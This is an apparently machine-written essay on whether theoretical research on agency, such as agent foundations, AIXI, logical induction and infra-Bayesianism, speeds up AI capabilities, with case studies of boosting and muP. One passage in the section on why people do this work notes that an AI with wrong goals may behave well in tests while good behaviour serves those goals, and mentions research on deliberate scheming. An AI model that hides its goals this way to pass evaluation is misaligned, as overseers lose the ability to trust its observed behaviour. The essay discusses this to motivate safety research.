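# Capabilities Spillovers from Theoretical Research on Agency

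## What theoretical agency research is and why its side effects matter

Theoretical agency research is mathematical and conceptual work on what goals, optimization, learning and decision-making are. It studies agents, which are things that act to achieve a goal, such as people, firms, mice and perhaps some computer programs. Philosophers, economists and mathematicians worked on these questions long before anyone worried about AI. A much smaller group has since taken them up, hoping to make advanced AI safe. Their branch is called agent foundations, and it began around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

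These researchers mostly produce definitions and theorems, and anyone who reads a theorem can use it. A result that helps one team understand an AI system might help another team build a more capable one. A capabilities spillover is a gain of this kind that comes from research with a different purpose.

### Goals, optimization, and a world with the agent inside it

It is hard to say what it means for a system to have a goal. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a scale that runs from a thermostat, through a chess engine, to a person who chooses an aim and pursues it for decades, and asks what increases along it. If a system has a goal whenever its behavior fits one, then everything has goals. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) points out that a rock would then have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

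*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit meets this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The definition excludes a rock that happens to block a pipe, since the rock would not grow if the pipe were wider. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way one time in four. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time and heading left 30%. If the probability that the cheese is on the right fell to 0.1, these odds would reverse, and a mouse that was after cheese and learned of the change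 would head left instead. By varying the cheese and the ice, an experimenter can work out which variable is the decision and which is the goal behind it.

If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so by this test it is not an agent. The thermostat and the engineers who designed it together count as an agent, because the engineers would have designed it differently if the heater cooled the room. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score), the training process passes the test, but the finished system, which no longer learns, generally fails it. This gives some support to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, which argues that any verdict on whether a system really has goals depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point, in this case where to draw the system's boundary.

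Optimization is a broader notion than agency. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of end points, even when something disturbs it on the way. Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the right answer, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong one. Builders with materials and a blueprint are similar, because if someone takes down a wall at night, they put it back in the morning. Billiard balls are not an optimizing system, since a small nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. A tree is an optimizing system, although Flint does not count it as a goal-directed agent.

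He also asks how small a change would point the system at a different target. Changing a few memory registers is enough to redirect a robot that moves a vase, but no small change will redirect a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley. Someone worried about AI would want to know which kind of system they were dealing with.

Learning about a world that contains the learner raises the most technical problems. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces them with two characters. The first, Alexei, plays a video game. He stands outside the game, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical model of Alexei. It considers every environment a computer program could generate, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but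 it shows clearly what ideal behavior would be for someone in Alexei's position.

Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store even one complete hypothesis about it, whereas standard Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of complete hypotheses and rules them out one by one. She can change herself, and has to make sure that her goals survive the change. Some of her parts may start to pursue their own aims. Even choosing is a puzzle for her, because her choice is itself a fact about the world.

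An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. If it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and the usual formula for the probability of an outcome B given an action A, P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), gives 0/0. An agent that reasons by proof can even end up taking the five. Suppose it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "taking five yields x and taking ten yields y", takes the five if it finds one with x greater than y, and otherwise takes the ten. Given enough time to search, it always takes the five. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic: if a formal system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P. Let P be "taking five yields five, and taking ten yields nothing". An agent that found a proof of P would take the five, which would make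 the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the ten and, in logic, an if-then statement with a false condition is true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five.

### Who does this work, and why

Few people do theoretical agency research. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that most of the theoretical agendas it sizes have ten or fewer full-time staff. The learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AIs, has three, with support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Coefficient Giving and two British government bodies. By comparison, the review estimates that more than 500 people work on the everyday training that companies use to improve how their models behave. The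 theorists include independent researchers, academics, a few scientists at AI companies, and Demski and Garrabrant, who are on the new team that Gillen announces in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.

Their case for the work begins with the limits of testing. A system with the wrong goals may behave well for as long as good behavior serves those goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that success in tests therefore becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, though it also calls the current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI limited. Gillen says that people who build AI, unlike most engineers, cannot reason precisely about situations that nobody has seen yet. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2023) hopes for something like Newton's *Principia* or the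 theory that settled what computers can and cannot do. He thinks theory is unusually important here because there may be only one chance to build a highly capable AI system safely.

Demski and Garrabrant are more guarded. They do not expect a future AI to take the wrong banknote, and they mostly decline to link particular puzzles to particular disasters. They claim that present concepts of agency fail in the realistic case, that developers who build powerful optimizers with those concepts will be in a bad position, and that ordinary capabilities research is unlikely to clear up the confusion. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, a dialogue among three people in the field, one speaker argues more briefly that most accounts of how AI goes wrong involve agents with unwanted goals, that existing theories of agency are little help against this, and that better theories look attainable.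 The speaker admits that the last step is the controversial one, and supports it mainly by pointing to how few people have tried.

Some people doubt that this kind of theory will ever apply to real machines. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair writes that he has never felt the need for an experiment in his work. A commenter on the essay objects that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that computation may have been an unusually easy idea to formalize. The commenter asks why, if the theory doesn't apply to today's models or to human beings, we should expect it to fit the AI that someone eventually builds. The objection also matters for side effects, because a theory that doesn't apply to real systems would do little good and little harm. Anyone who calls the work vital for safety but useless for capabilities needs to explain why the understanding would help with only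 one of them.

### Some terms

An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, whatever goals it serves. To adapt an example of Levine's, a delivery drone can fly just as far carrying a bomb as carrying a pizza. Alignment means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. A taxi driver who takes the short route to your address, rather than a longer one to raise the fare, is aligned with you in this sense.

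Three more terms come from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. *Externalities, scarcity, and abundance* (Frischmann and Ramello, 2023) gives the examples of a loud laugh that bothers people reading in a coffeehouse and a flower garden that pleases people on their way to the bus. An activity has a mixed externality when its effects on outsiders include both benefits and harms, as when the same garden pleases passersby but gives a neighbor hay fever. A public good is one that a person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using, such as quiet on a bus, which all the passengers can enjoy at once.

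People who discuss these side effects often call research "dual-use", and they mean different things by it. Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, separates three senses:

- **One device, two uses.** Nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs. This is a fact about the technology, and one can state it without knowing who else is working on what.
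- **Progress on both alignment and capabilities.** Steiner's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Alignment researchers worked on it first, and it then proved valuable commercially because it gets models to do tasks that are hard to specify.
- **A prerequisite to both good and bad later technologies.** Steiner pictures research as a game in which players unlock technologies one after another, and in which some versions of superintelligent AI are safe and others are not. A technology is good if unlocking it raises the chance that a safe version comes first, given what the other players are doing.

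The prerequisite sense fits theory best. A theorem about agents is seldom a device, and it seldom raises or lowers a test score today. Steiner grants that abstract work on what alignment means is less useful to other people than applied work is. If such theory does harm by advancing capabilities, most of that harm probably comes from what others build on it years later. This makes the harm hard to measure, and it means the same theorem could be harmless in one decade and harmful in the next, depending on who is ready to use it.

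### The case for funding, and the worry

The case for funding alignment theory is that it is a public good. Once a theorem is public, every developer can use it, its author cannot charge them, and the benefit of safer AI reaches people who paid nothing toward it. Frischmann and Ramello give the standard prediction that people deciding how much to invest in such activities leave out the benefits to others, and so invest too little. A company has good reason to fund research that improves its own products, but much less reason to fund understanding that it will share with its rivals. Philanthropists and governments should therefore make up the difference.

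But the openness that makes the theorem a public good also puts it in the hands of people who only want a more powerful system. The worry about this, set out in full, has four premises:

1. Theory of agency can raise AI capabilities.
2. The gain would not have come as soon without it.
3. Faster capabilities progress is harmful on balance.
4. The harm is large relative to the safety gain.

Therefore the funding of the research, its publication, or the choice of institution that hosts it should change.

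The argument needs all four. Someone might agree that a result such as logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, could help AI developers, and still think they would have managed without it. As Demski and Garrabrant note, evolution produced human brains by brute search, without any of this understanding. But their own reason for doing the work suggests the opposite. If ordinary capabilities research will not resolve the confusions by itself, and resolving them would help people build AI, then the theorists would be making some advances happen sooner.

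Some researchers in the field support the third premise. Altair thinks one more person would do more good slowing AI down than working on agent foundations, though he makes an exception for himself because he is best at theory. Gillen also ranks delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence above most technical safety work. MIRI has already put the conclusion into practice, deciding in 2018 to keep its results internal unless someone made a case for releasing them.

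Any harm from the spillover would be an externality because it would fall on people who had no say in the grant or the paper. The theorist gets a result, the funder gets some progress on safety, and a company that picks up the idea gets a better product sooner, while everyone else bears the added danger. On Frischmann and Ramello's definition, however, an effect is external only to the extent that the people deciding fail to take full account of it. A funder whose whole purpose is to reduce the risk from AI presumably takes account of some of the danger already, so only the part it leaves out is an externality. Whether the externality is harmful also depends on the third premise. If faster progress is good on balance, the spillover is a benefit that others get without paying for it, and a further reason to fund the work.

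The next sections cover the premises in order, starting with whether theories of learning and agency have ever made a working AI system more capable.

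## How theories of learning and agency have reached working AI systems

The first premise of the worry is that theory of this kind can make AI systems more capable, and in some cases it has. In the late 1980s two theorists asked an abstract question about what it takes to learn from examples, and by 2001 engineers were using the answer to find faces in video. A theory of very wide neural networks now influences how companies train language models. Other theories have affected people more than machines, or have had no visible effect on working AI.

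### Boosting

Suppose a program has to learn to identify spam from thousands of emails that people have labeled. A crude rule, such as "call it spam if it mentions a prize", will be right a little more often than a coin flip. In learning theory, a weak learner is a method that can always find a rule slightly better than chance. A strong learner can make its error rate as low as required, given enough examples. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every problem that has a weak learner also has a strong one.

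Leslie Valiant published a mathematical definition of learning in 1984. He and Michael Kearns later asked, as a purely theoretical question, whether a looser definition would make any more problems learnable. Robert Schapire proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990) that it would not.

His proof gives a procedure. The weak learner first produces a rule. It is then given examples chosen so that this rule is right on exactly half of them, and it produces a second rule that beats a coin flip on those examples. The second rule must therefore contain something that the first one lacked. A third rule comes from examples on which the first two disagree, and the three rules vote. If each rule has an error rate of e on its own examples, the vote has an error rate of at most 3e² − 2e³. Three rules that are wrong 40% of the time give a vote that is wrong at most about 35% of the time. Combining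 three such votes in the same way lowers the figure to 28%, and another round lowers it to 20%. The process can continue as long as the weak learner can beat a coin flip on whatever examples it gets.

This was clumsy to use because every round triples the number of rules. In the mid-1990s Schapire and Yoav Freund found a much simpler method, AdaBoost, which starts by giving every training example equal weight. In each round the weak learner finds a rule that does well on the weighted examples, and AdaBoost then shifts weight toward the examples the rule got wrong. If the rule's weighted error rate is ε, AdaBoost multiplies the weights of those examples by √((1 − ε)/ε), divides the other weights by the same number, and rescales all the weights to add up to one.

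If ten emails each have a weight of 0.1 and the first rule is wrong about three of them, its error rate ε is 0.3 and the multiplier is about 1.53. After rescaling, the three mistakes weigh about 0.167 each and the other seven emails about 0.071 each. The mistakes now carry half of the total weight, so the first rule does no better than chance on the new weights, and the weak learner has to look for a different rule. At the end all the rules vote, and the more accurate ones get more votes. A rule with error rate ε gets ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε) votes, which is 0.42 for an error rate of 30% and 1.10 for an error rate of 10%.

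Freund and Schapire also proved how fast this works. If every rule beats a coin flip by at least γ, then after T rounds the vote is wrong on at most a fraction e^(−2γ²T) of the training examples. With rules that are right 60% of the time, 346 rounds are enough to classify 1,000 training examples without a mistake. That does not guarantee good results on new examples, but in practice they were often very good.

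In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones built a face detector fast enough for live video by using AdaBoost to pick out a small number of useful features from a huge collection of comparisons between light and dark patches of an image. Later forms of boosting became a standard tool for data in tables, such as sales records or medical measurements. When Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin presented their boosting program XGBoost in 2016, they reported that it had been used in 17 of the 29 winning entries described on the blog of the competition site Kaggle in 2015.

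So a theorem can turn into a capability quite directly, and in this case it took about ten years to get from the question to a practical algorithm. It helped that Schapire proved that a strong learner exists by showing how to build one. A proof without a construction would also have answered Kearns and Valiant's question, but it would not have given engineers an algorithm to implement.

### A recipe for training large networks

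Developers of neural networks have mostly made progress by trying things and keeping what works, so theory has changed their practice in fewer cases. The best-known case is maximal update parametrization, or muP.

Before training a network, developers have to choose a few settings that training does not adjust. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each step of training moves the network's weights. If it is too low, training wastes computing time, and if it is too high, the network's outputs grow out of control. Training a model with billions of weights dozens of times to compare settings is too expensive, so developers would rather tune a small model and copy its settings to the large one.

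In the standard setup, the best learning rate depends on the network's width (the number of units in each layer), so a rate tuned at one width may not suit another. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers with widths from 256 to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten.

Their simplest example explains the drift. A tiny network multiplies a number x by each of n weights called U, multiplies each result by its partner among n further weights called V, and adds everything up. Its output is (V·U)x, where V·U is the sum of the n products of paired weights. In the standard setup, the U weights start at a size of about 1 and the V weights at about 1/√n, with random signs. Most of the products cancel, so V·U comes to about 1 at any width n. One training step at a learning rate of 1 then adds a small multiple θ of U to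 V, and the same multiple of V to U. The new V·U includes the term θ(U·U). Because U·U is a sum of squares, nothing cancels, and the term comes to about θn. If θ is 0.01, the step adds about 1 to V·U at width 100 and about 100 at width 10,000. A learning rate that suits the narrow network is therefore far too high for the wide one.

Lowering the learning rate everywhere would stop the explosion, but the layer of a language model that represents individual words would then hardly learn, because at a given learning rate it changes by the same amount per step at any width. muP therefore scales each layer separately. In the tiny network, it starts the V weights at 1/n instead of 1/√n, divides V's learning rate by n, and multiplies U's by n. The troublesome term becomes θ(U·U)/n, and both it and a matching term, θn(V·V), are about θ. One step now changes V·U by about 2θ whether n is a hundred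 or ten thousand, so the same learning rate can work for both networks.

Yang and colleagues describe the paper as the first major practical payoff of a series of theoretical papers on neural networks, but they could not fully explain why the method is useful. The best settings have to stop changing at a width where widening the network further still improves its performance, since otherwise there would be no point in training the larger model. They observed this in their experiments but left the explanation to future work.

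"Tensor Programs V" tested the method on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights. It tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights and copied the best to the full model. The search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once, rather than 256 times. The full model reached a loss (prediction error) of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a version that others had already tuned well. Training collapsed when settings were copied in the standard setup.

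To choose training settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, the researchers tuned a model 168 times smaller, using 7% as much compute as the main training run. The resulting large model performed comparably to the published GPT-3 model of twice the size. They also retrained the original model as a baseline, but report two flaws in that comparison. They mistakenly gave the baseline an older form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other, and they trained the muP model with more precise arithmetic because it kept breaking down without it. Some of the improvement in loss, from 2.03 to 1.98, may come from these differences. On one test of predicting the last word of a passage, the muP model did better than the baseline with no worked examples and worse with several.

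A small translation experiment gives cleaner evidence. The researchers gave muP and direct tuning the same computing budget for tuning and repeated the whole search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with muP and 35.00 with direct tuning. The methods differed more in reliability, with 25th-percentile scores of 35.27 for muP and 33.62 for direct tuning.

Many language models with published recipes have used some variant of muP, including models from Cohere and the Falcon team, according to *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025). The evidence on more secretive companies is indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, the configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites a muP paper that some OpenAI staff helped write. Researchers also keep adapting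 muP to new model designs. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the chipmaker Cerebras, worked out the scaling for grouped-query attention, a variant of attention now common in language models.

Kosson and colleagues nevertheless think that the theory is mostly wrong about why the recipe works. muP assumes that in a wide network the updates line up with a layer's inputs more closely than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows with the square root of the width. They found that this held only briefly, at the start of training. The factor soon fell to about one at every width, and from then on muP's scaling would make a wide network's updates too small. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and the version that works well with muP makes up for the small updates by gradually cancelling muP's scaling. muP's main lasting effect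 is therefore to start wide networks off gently, and developers can get much the same benefit by raising the learning rate more slowly at the beginning.

Other recent results are mixed. On models of customer behavior with 10 million to 500 million weights, *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) found that muP kept the best learning rate within a factor of two across sizes, compared with a factor of five for the default setup, but the default setup had the lower loss at every size. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) relied on experiments instead of theory. They trained models of up to 3 billion weights at various learning rates and fitted a curve to the results. According to the curve, doubling the size of the model lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the training data lowers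 it by about 22%. At both 4 billion and 12 billion weights, the fitted rate gave better results than muP. Their models were mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each word. For the largest models of this type, *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) calls reliable transfer of settings an open problem.

muP is still a real case of theory helping developers, since it saved them computing time and sometimes gave them a better model. But its success owes something to luck, because the recipe worked for reasons that the theory didn't include. The curve-fitting results also suggest that developers could have found a good substitute by experiment.

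### AIXI and the people who studied it

Boosting and muP are theories of learning. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is a theory of agency, and it also came with a precise formula. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the action that AIXI takes at time t as:

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m} r_{t+m}}\left[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

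The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that might be generating the agent's world, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is the computer that runs it. The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that, given the agent's actions, would produce a particular history of observations o and rewards r. This gives the plausibility of one possible future. The square bracket is the total reward in that future, from now until m steps ahead. The alternating sums and maximums work backward through the steps to find the best action now. The sums average over what the world might do, and the maximums choose the best action at each step.

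The learning half of AIXI comes with a strong guarantee. If the shortest program for the true environment is K bits long, the expected squared errors in AIXI's predictions add up to at most K ln 2, however long it runs. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that total is less than 700.

No computer can run AIXI, so Veness and colleagues replaced its planning and learning with practical approximations. To plan, their agent samples a few hundred or a few thousand possible futures and explores the promising ones further, instead of working through them all. To learn, it considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and gives simpler models more weight.

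The agent learned several small games without being given the rules, including tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game, and a simplified Pacman in which it could see only its immediate surroundings. It matched or beat two rival general-purpose learners in every game on which they were compared. But it was slow, needing 500,000 rounds of experience and about four seconds of computation per move to play near-perfect tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random. The poker game took five million rounds. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter still called the work a practical breakthrough that had finally muted the criticism that his subject was only a theory.

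AIXI has led to little practical engineering, though. Today's AI systems do not average over programs weighted by length, at least not explicitly. The two practical methods in the approximation also came from other researchers, who had published the planning method in 2006 and the prediction method in 1995. Veness and colleagues extended both methods and used AIXI to define what the combined system should approximate.

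AIXI's effect on people is easier to see. Shane Legg began a doctorate under Hutter in Switzerland in 2003 and wrote his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), about AIXI. The thesis abstract describes AIXI's main use up to then as a theoretical tool for studying very intelligent machines, although one attempt to approximate it had produced a better version of a standard learning algorithm. Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, according to TIME's profile of Legg. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the next year, aiming to build AI that could do practically any mental task a person can. Hutter joined the company in 2019.

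DeepMind made its name with a system that learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score, at about the level of a professional games tester. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes the system and lists 19 authors, including Legg, Joel Veness and David Silver. Veness and Silver had both worked on the AIXI approximation, and Veness had also helped create the collection of Atari games that researchers used as a test.

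The algorithm takes very little from AIXI. It combines deep neural networks with Q-learning, a method from around 1990 that estimates how much reward each action will lead to. AIXI consists of a model of its environment and a way of planning ahead, and the algorithm has neither. But the paper opens with the goal of building a single algorithm that can master a wide range of tasks, and for this it cites Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition of machine intelligence. On that definition, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it does well across many environments. Using one program with the same settings for 49 games is a natural way to pursue that goal.

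It is hard to say how much of DeepMind would have existed without AIXI. Legg told TIME that a book by Ray Kurzweil had convinced him, before his doctorate, that human-level AI might arrive by 2028, so he may well have started a company like DeepMind whatever he had studied. He also went on to lead the company's work on the safety of advanced AI, so if AIXI gets some of the credit or blame for DeepMind, it gets some for that work too. AIXI's influence came mostly from giving a few ambitious people a precise idea of general intelligence, rather than from the use of its formula in later software. At the time, as Hutter complained, most AI researchers avoided the subject.

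### Logical induction

The best-known result from agent foundations itself is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. True statements of arithmetic all imply one another, so if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a person who hasn't calculated the digit would give 7 a probability of 10%, which seems reasonable.

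*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines good reasoning of this sort with a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, and the reasoner's probabilities are the prices. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 50%, anyone can buy or sell its share for 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while following a reasonably fast program and risking only a limited amount.

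Suppose, for example, that the market kept charging 30 cents for shares in "this digit of π is a 7", for one distant digit after another. A trader could sell all of these shares. About one in ten would pay out a dollar, so the trader would make about 20 cents per share, forever. The criterion rules this out, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor learns any pattern in mathematics that a fast program could exploit, often long before it could prove the individual cases. They also show that it develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

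"Logical Induction" gives an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. In effect, the algorithm simulates more and more traders over time, each with a limited budget, and sets prices at which their combined trades make almost nothing. This takes an enormous amount of computation. The paper adds that most of the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and that the algorithm can't decide what is worth thinking about. The paper calls its account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

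In MIRI's 2018 research update, Nate Soares, then head of the institute, quotes Anna Salamon, a board member. She recalls that the staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction "wasn't dangerous" before they released it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no engineering. They had done something similar with timeless decision theory, which was even more abstract. The update also announced MIRI's policy of keeping most results internal. In it, Soares writes that machine-learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction". He was still excited by the work, because a few years earlier nobody could have written down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts.

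The check's conclusion seems to have been right so far. Ten years after publication, the visible uses of logical induction are in further theoretical work. For example, Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) applies a related idea to agents that have to make decisions. No well-known AI system relies on logical induction, though a company that had found a use for it might not disclose it.

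AIXI can consider any world that a program could generate, but no program can generate AIXI, so it can't consider a world that contains another agent like itself. MIRI researchers helped get around this limit with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the same oracle. When any definite answer would lead to a contradiction, the oracle answers at random. With reflective oracles, two ideal agents can each predict the other without an endless regress.

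A team of mostly Google researchers, including Hutter, used this construction in a long theoretical paper, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). They describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in the world, and they take the idea of an agent that is part of its environment from Demski and Garrabrant. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When two copies of one of these agents play, each can treat its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so both cooperate. In standard game theory, both would defect.

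The paper is about ideal agents that nobody could run, but its stated motivation is the practical problem that current training methods work badly when several agents are learning at once. The researchers want AI agents that can negotiate and coordinate with people and with one another, and they point out that today's language-model agents, which predict both what they will see and what they will do, already resemble the ideal ones. Here a company's research team is drawing on agent foundations in the hope of building more capable agents. If this work ever produces a better training method, the first premise will hold for agent foundations as well as for theory in general.

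### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

In the 2018 update, Soares offers two comparisons for what MIRI's research might turn out to be like, one of which is interval arithmetic. Computers round numbers off, and the errors can build up over a long calculation. Interval arithmetic represents each number as a lower and an upper bound, and every operation returns bounds that are sure to contain the true answer. It takes careful thought to work out and doesn't make any calculation faster. People use it only to be certain that an error is no larger than they assumed. If theory of agency is like this, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible.

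Soares's other comparison is probability theory, which isn't enough by itself to distinguish pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability theory, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning, and researchers still think in its terms. If the theory of agency is like probability theory, Soares writes, it is much less clear that publishing would do good. He also thinks it is very hard to tell in advance which of the two comparisons will fit a new idea.

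None of the four cases is much like interval arithmetic. Boosting came with a guarantee, but people used it because it gave better answers. muP made training cheaper, which is nearly the opposite of what interval arithmetic does. muP isn't much like probability theory either, since it is a tool for one job and developers can replace it with another. Boosting is a little more like probability theory, because it changed how researchers thought about combining simple models, though only in one part of the field. Both may be better compared to an improved engine part, which helps whoever installs it and leaves the rest of the machine unchanged.

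AIXI resembles probability theory on a small scale, because it shaped what some influential people were trying to build, though they used other methods to build it. Logical induction is the hardest to classify. It has made no AI system faster or safer, so it lacks the practical value of interval arithmetic. Because it extends probability theory to mathematics, it is a natural candidate for Soares's more worrying comparison. Ten years of little use is only weak evidence against that, since mathematicians began to work out probability theory in the 1650s, about three centuries before anyone used it to make a machine learn.

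Four cases cannot show how often theory leads to capabilities. Boosting and muP are famous because they worked, and learning theorists have published a great many theorems that no engineer has used. A skeptic could add that people bring up muP so often because deep learning offers few other examples. Theory's influence is also easy to undercount. An algorithm leaves a record in code and citations, but a definition that changes what someone thinks is worth building may leave none, and companies keep many of their training methods secret. Past cases show that the first premise can hold, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely it is to hold for the next theorem.

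These examples do suggest which theorems to watch. The clearest gains came from theories of how a system learns, such as boosting and muP, which don't address what the system is trying to achieve. Even AIXI takes its goal from outside, as a reward that arrives with each observation. Nearly every developer wants a system that learns more from the same data and computing power, but most already have a score for it to maximize, so few think they need a theory of what goals are.

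This only partly reassures people who study goals. Developers sometimes find that they have a problem with goals, as they did before reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came from experiments rather than from a theory of agency. Much of what agent foundations researchers study is also learning, because an agent that is smaller than its world has to learn about that world. Logical induction is a theory of learning about mathematics, and infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory, which alignment researchers are working on now, are also theories of learning.

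## Two current theories with disputed uses: infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory

Infra-Bayesianism and singular learning theory are both unfinished, so nobody can yet know whether they will make AI systems more capable. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to learn and act when the world is too complicated for any of the learner's hypotheses to be true. Singular learning theory, which applies to neural networks, is about which solution a learner settles on when many would fit the data. A leading researcher in each field has treated the possibility that the work could help AI developers as a real risk. So far, only singular learning theory has produced a result in a model with billions of weights.

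### Learning when every hypothesis is false

Most theories of learning assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Emmy, the agent who lives inside the world she acts on, can't assume this, because the world is bigger than she is. Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, explained the problem on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. Theorems guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will converge on what actually happens if the truth is among the Bayesian's hypotheses, she said, but those guarantees don't hold if it isn't.

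Suppose someone draws a ball from an urn every minute. Before each draw, an agent can bet on red, which pays 10 if the ball is red and nothing otherwise, or take a sure 4. The bet is worth taking if the chance of red is above 0.4. The agent sees every ball, assumes the chance never changes, and estimates it from the balls so far. But the person running the game adjusts the urn so that the chance of red is 0.3 when the agent is about to bet and 0.6 when it is about to take the sure 4.

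Whenever its estimate is above 0.4, the agent bets, red comes up less often, and the estimate falls. Whenever the estimate is below 0.4, the agent takes the sure 4, red comes up more often, and the estimate rises. The estimate therefore hovers around 0.4 forever, and the agent bets two-thirds of the time. It earns about 3.33 per round, less than the 4 it would get by never betting. More data doesn't help, because the true explanation isn't among the agent's hypotheses.

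Adding a hypothesis about a person who adjusts the urn would fix this case, but the person might follow some other rule, and no agent can list every rule that a mind as complex as its own might follow. Infra-Bayesianism instead lets a hypothesis leave things open. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, such as "the chance of red is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6 in each round, for whatever reason". The agent values each option at its expected payoff in the worst case:

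$$\mathbb{E}_{\Psi}[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]$$

Here Ψ is the set, μ is any distribution in it, and f is the payoff. The agent picks the option with the highest value. At worst, the bet is a 0.3 chance of 10, which is worth 3, so the agent takes the sure 4. A Bayesian who settles on 0.45, the middle of the range, values the bet at 4.5 and takes it.

If the chance really is 0.45 in every round, the cautious agent loses an average of half a point each time by not betting. But it can consider many sets of distributions at once and learn which of them fit the world, just as a Bayesian learns which single distribution does. If experience supports the narrower hypothesis that the chance always stays between 0.42 and 0.5, the bet's worst-case average payoff rises to 4.2 points, and the agent starts to bet.

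A Bayesian can't get the same result by averaging over everything in the set. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others come from some process too complex to model. The set of all distributions in which every second bit is zero makes no prediction about the other bits. Any average of those distributions is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the other bits, and those predictions may be badly wrong.

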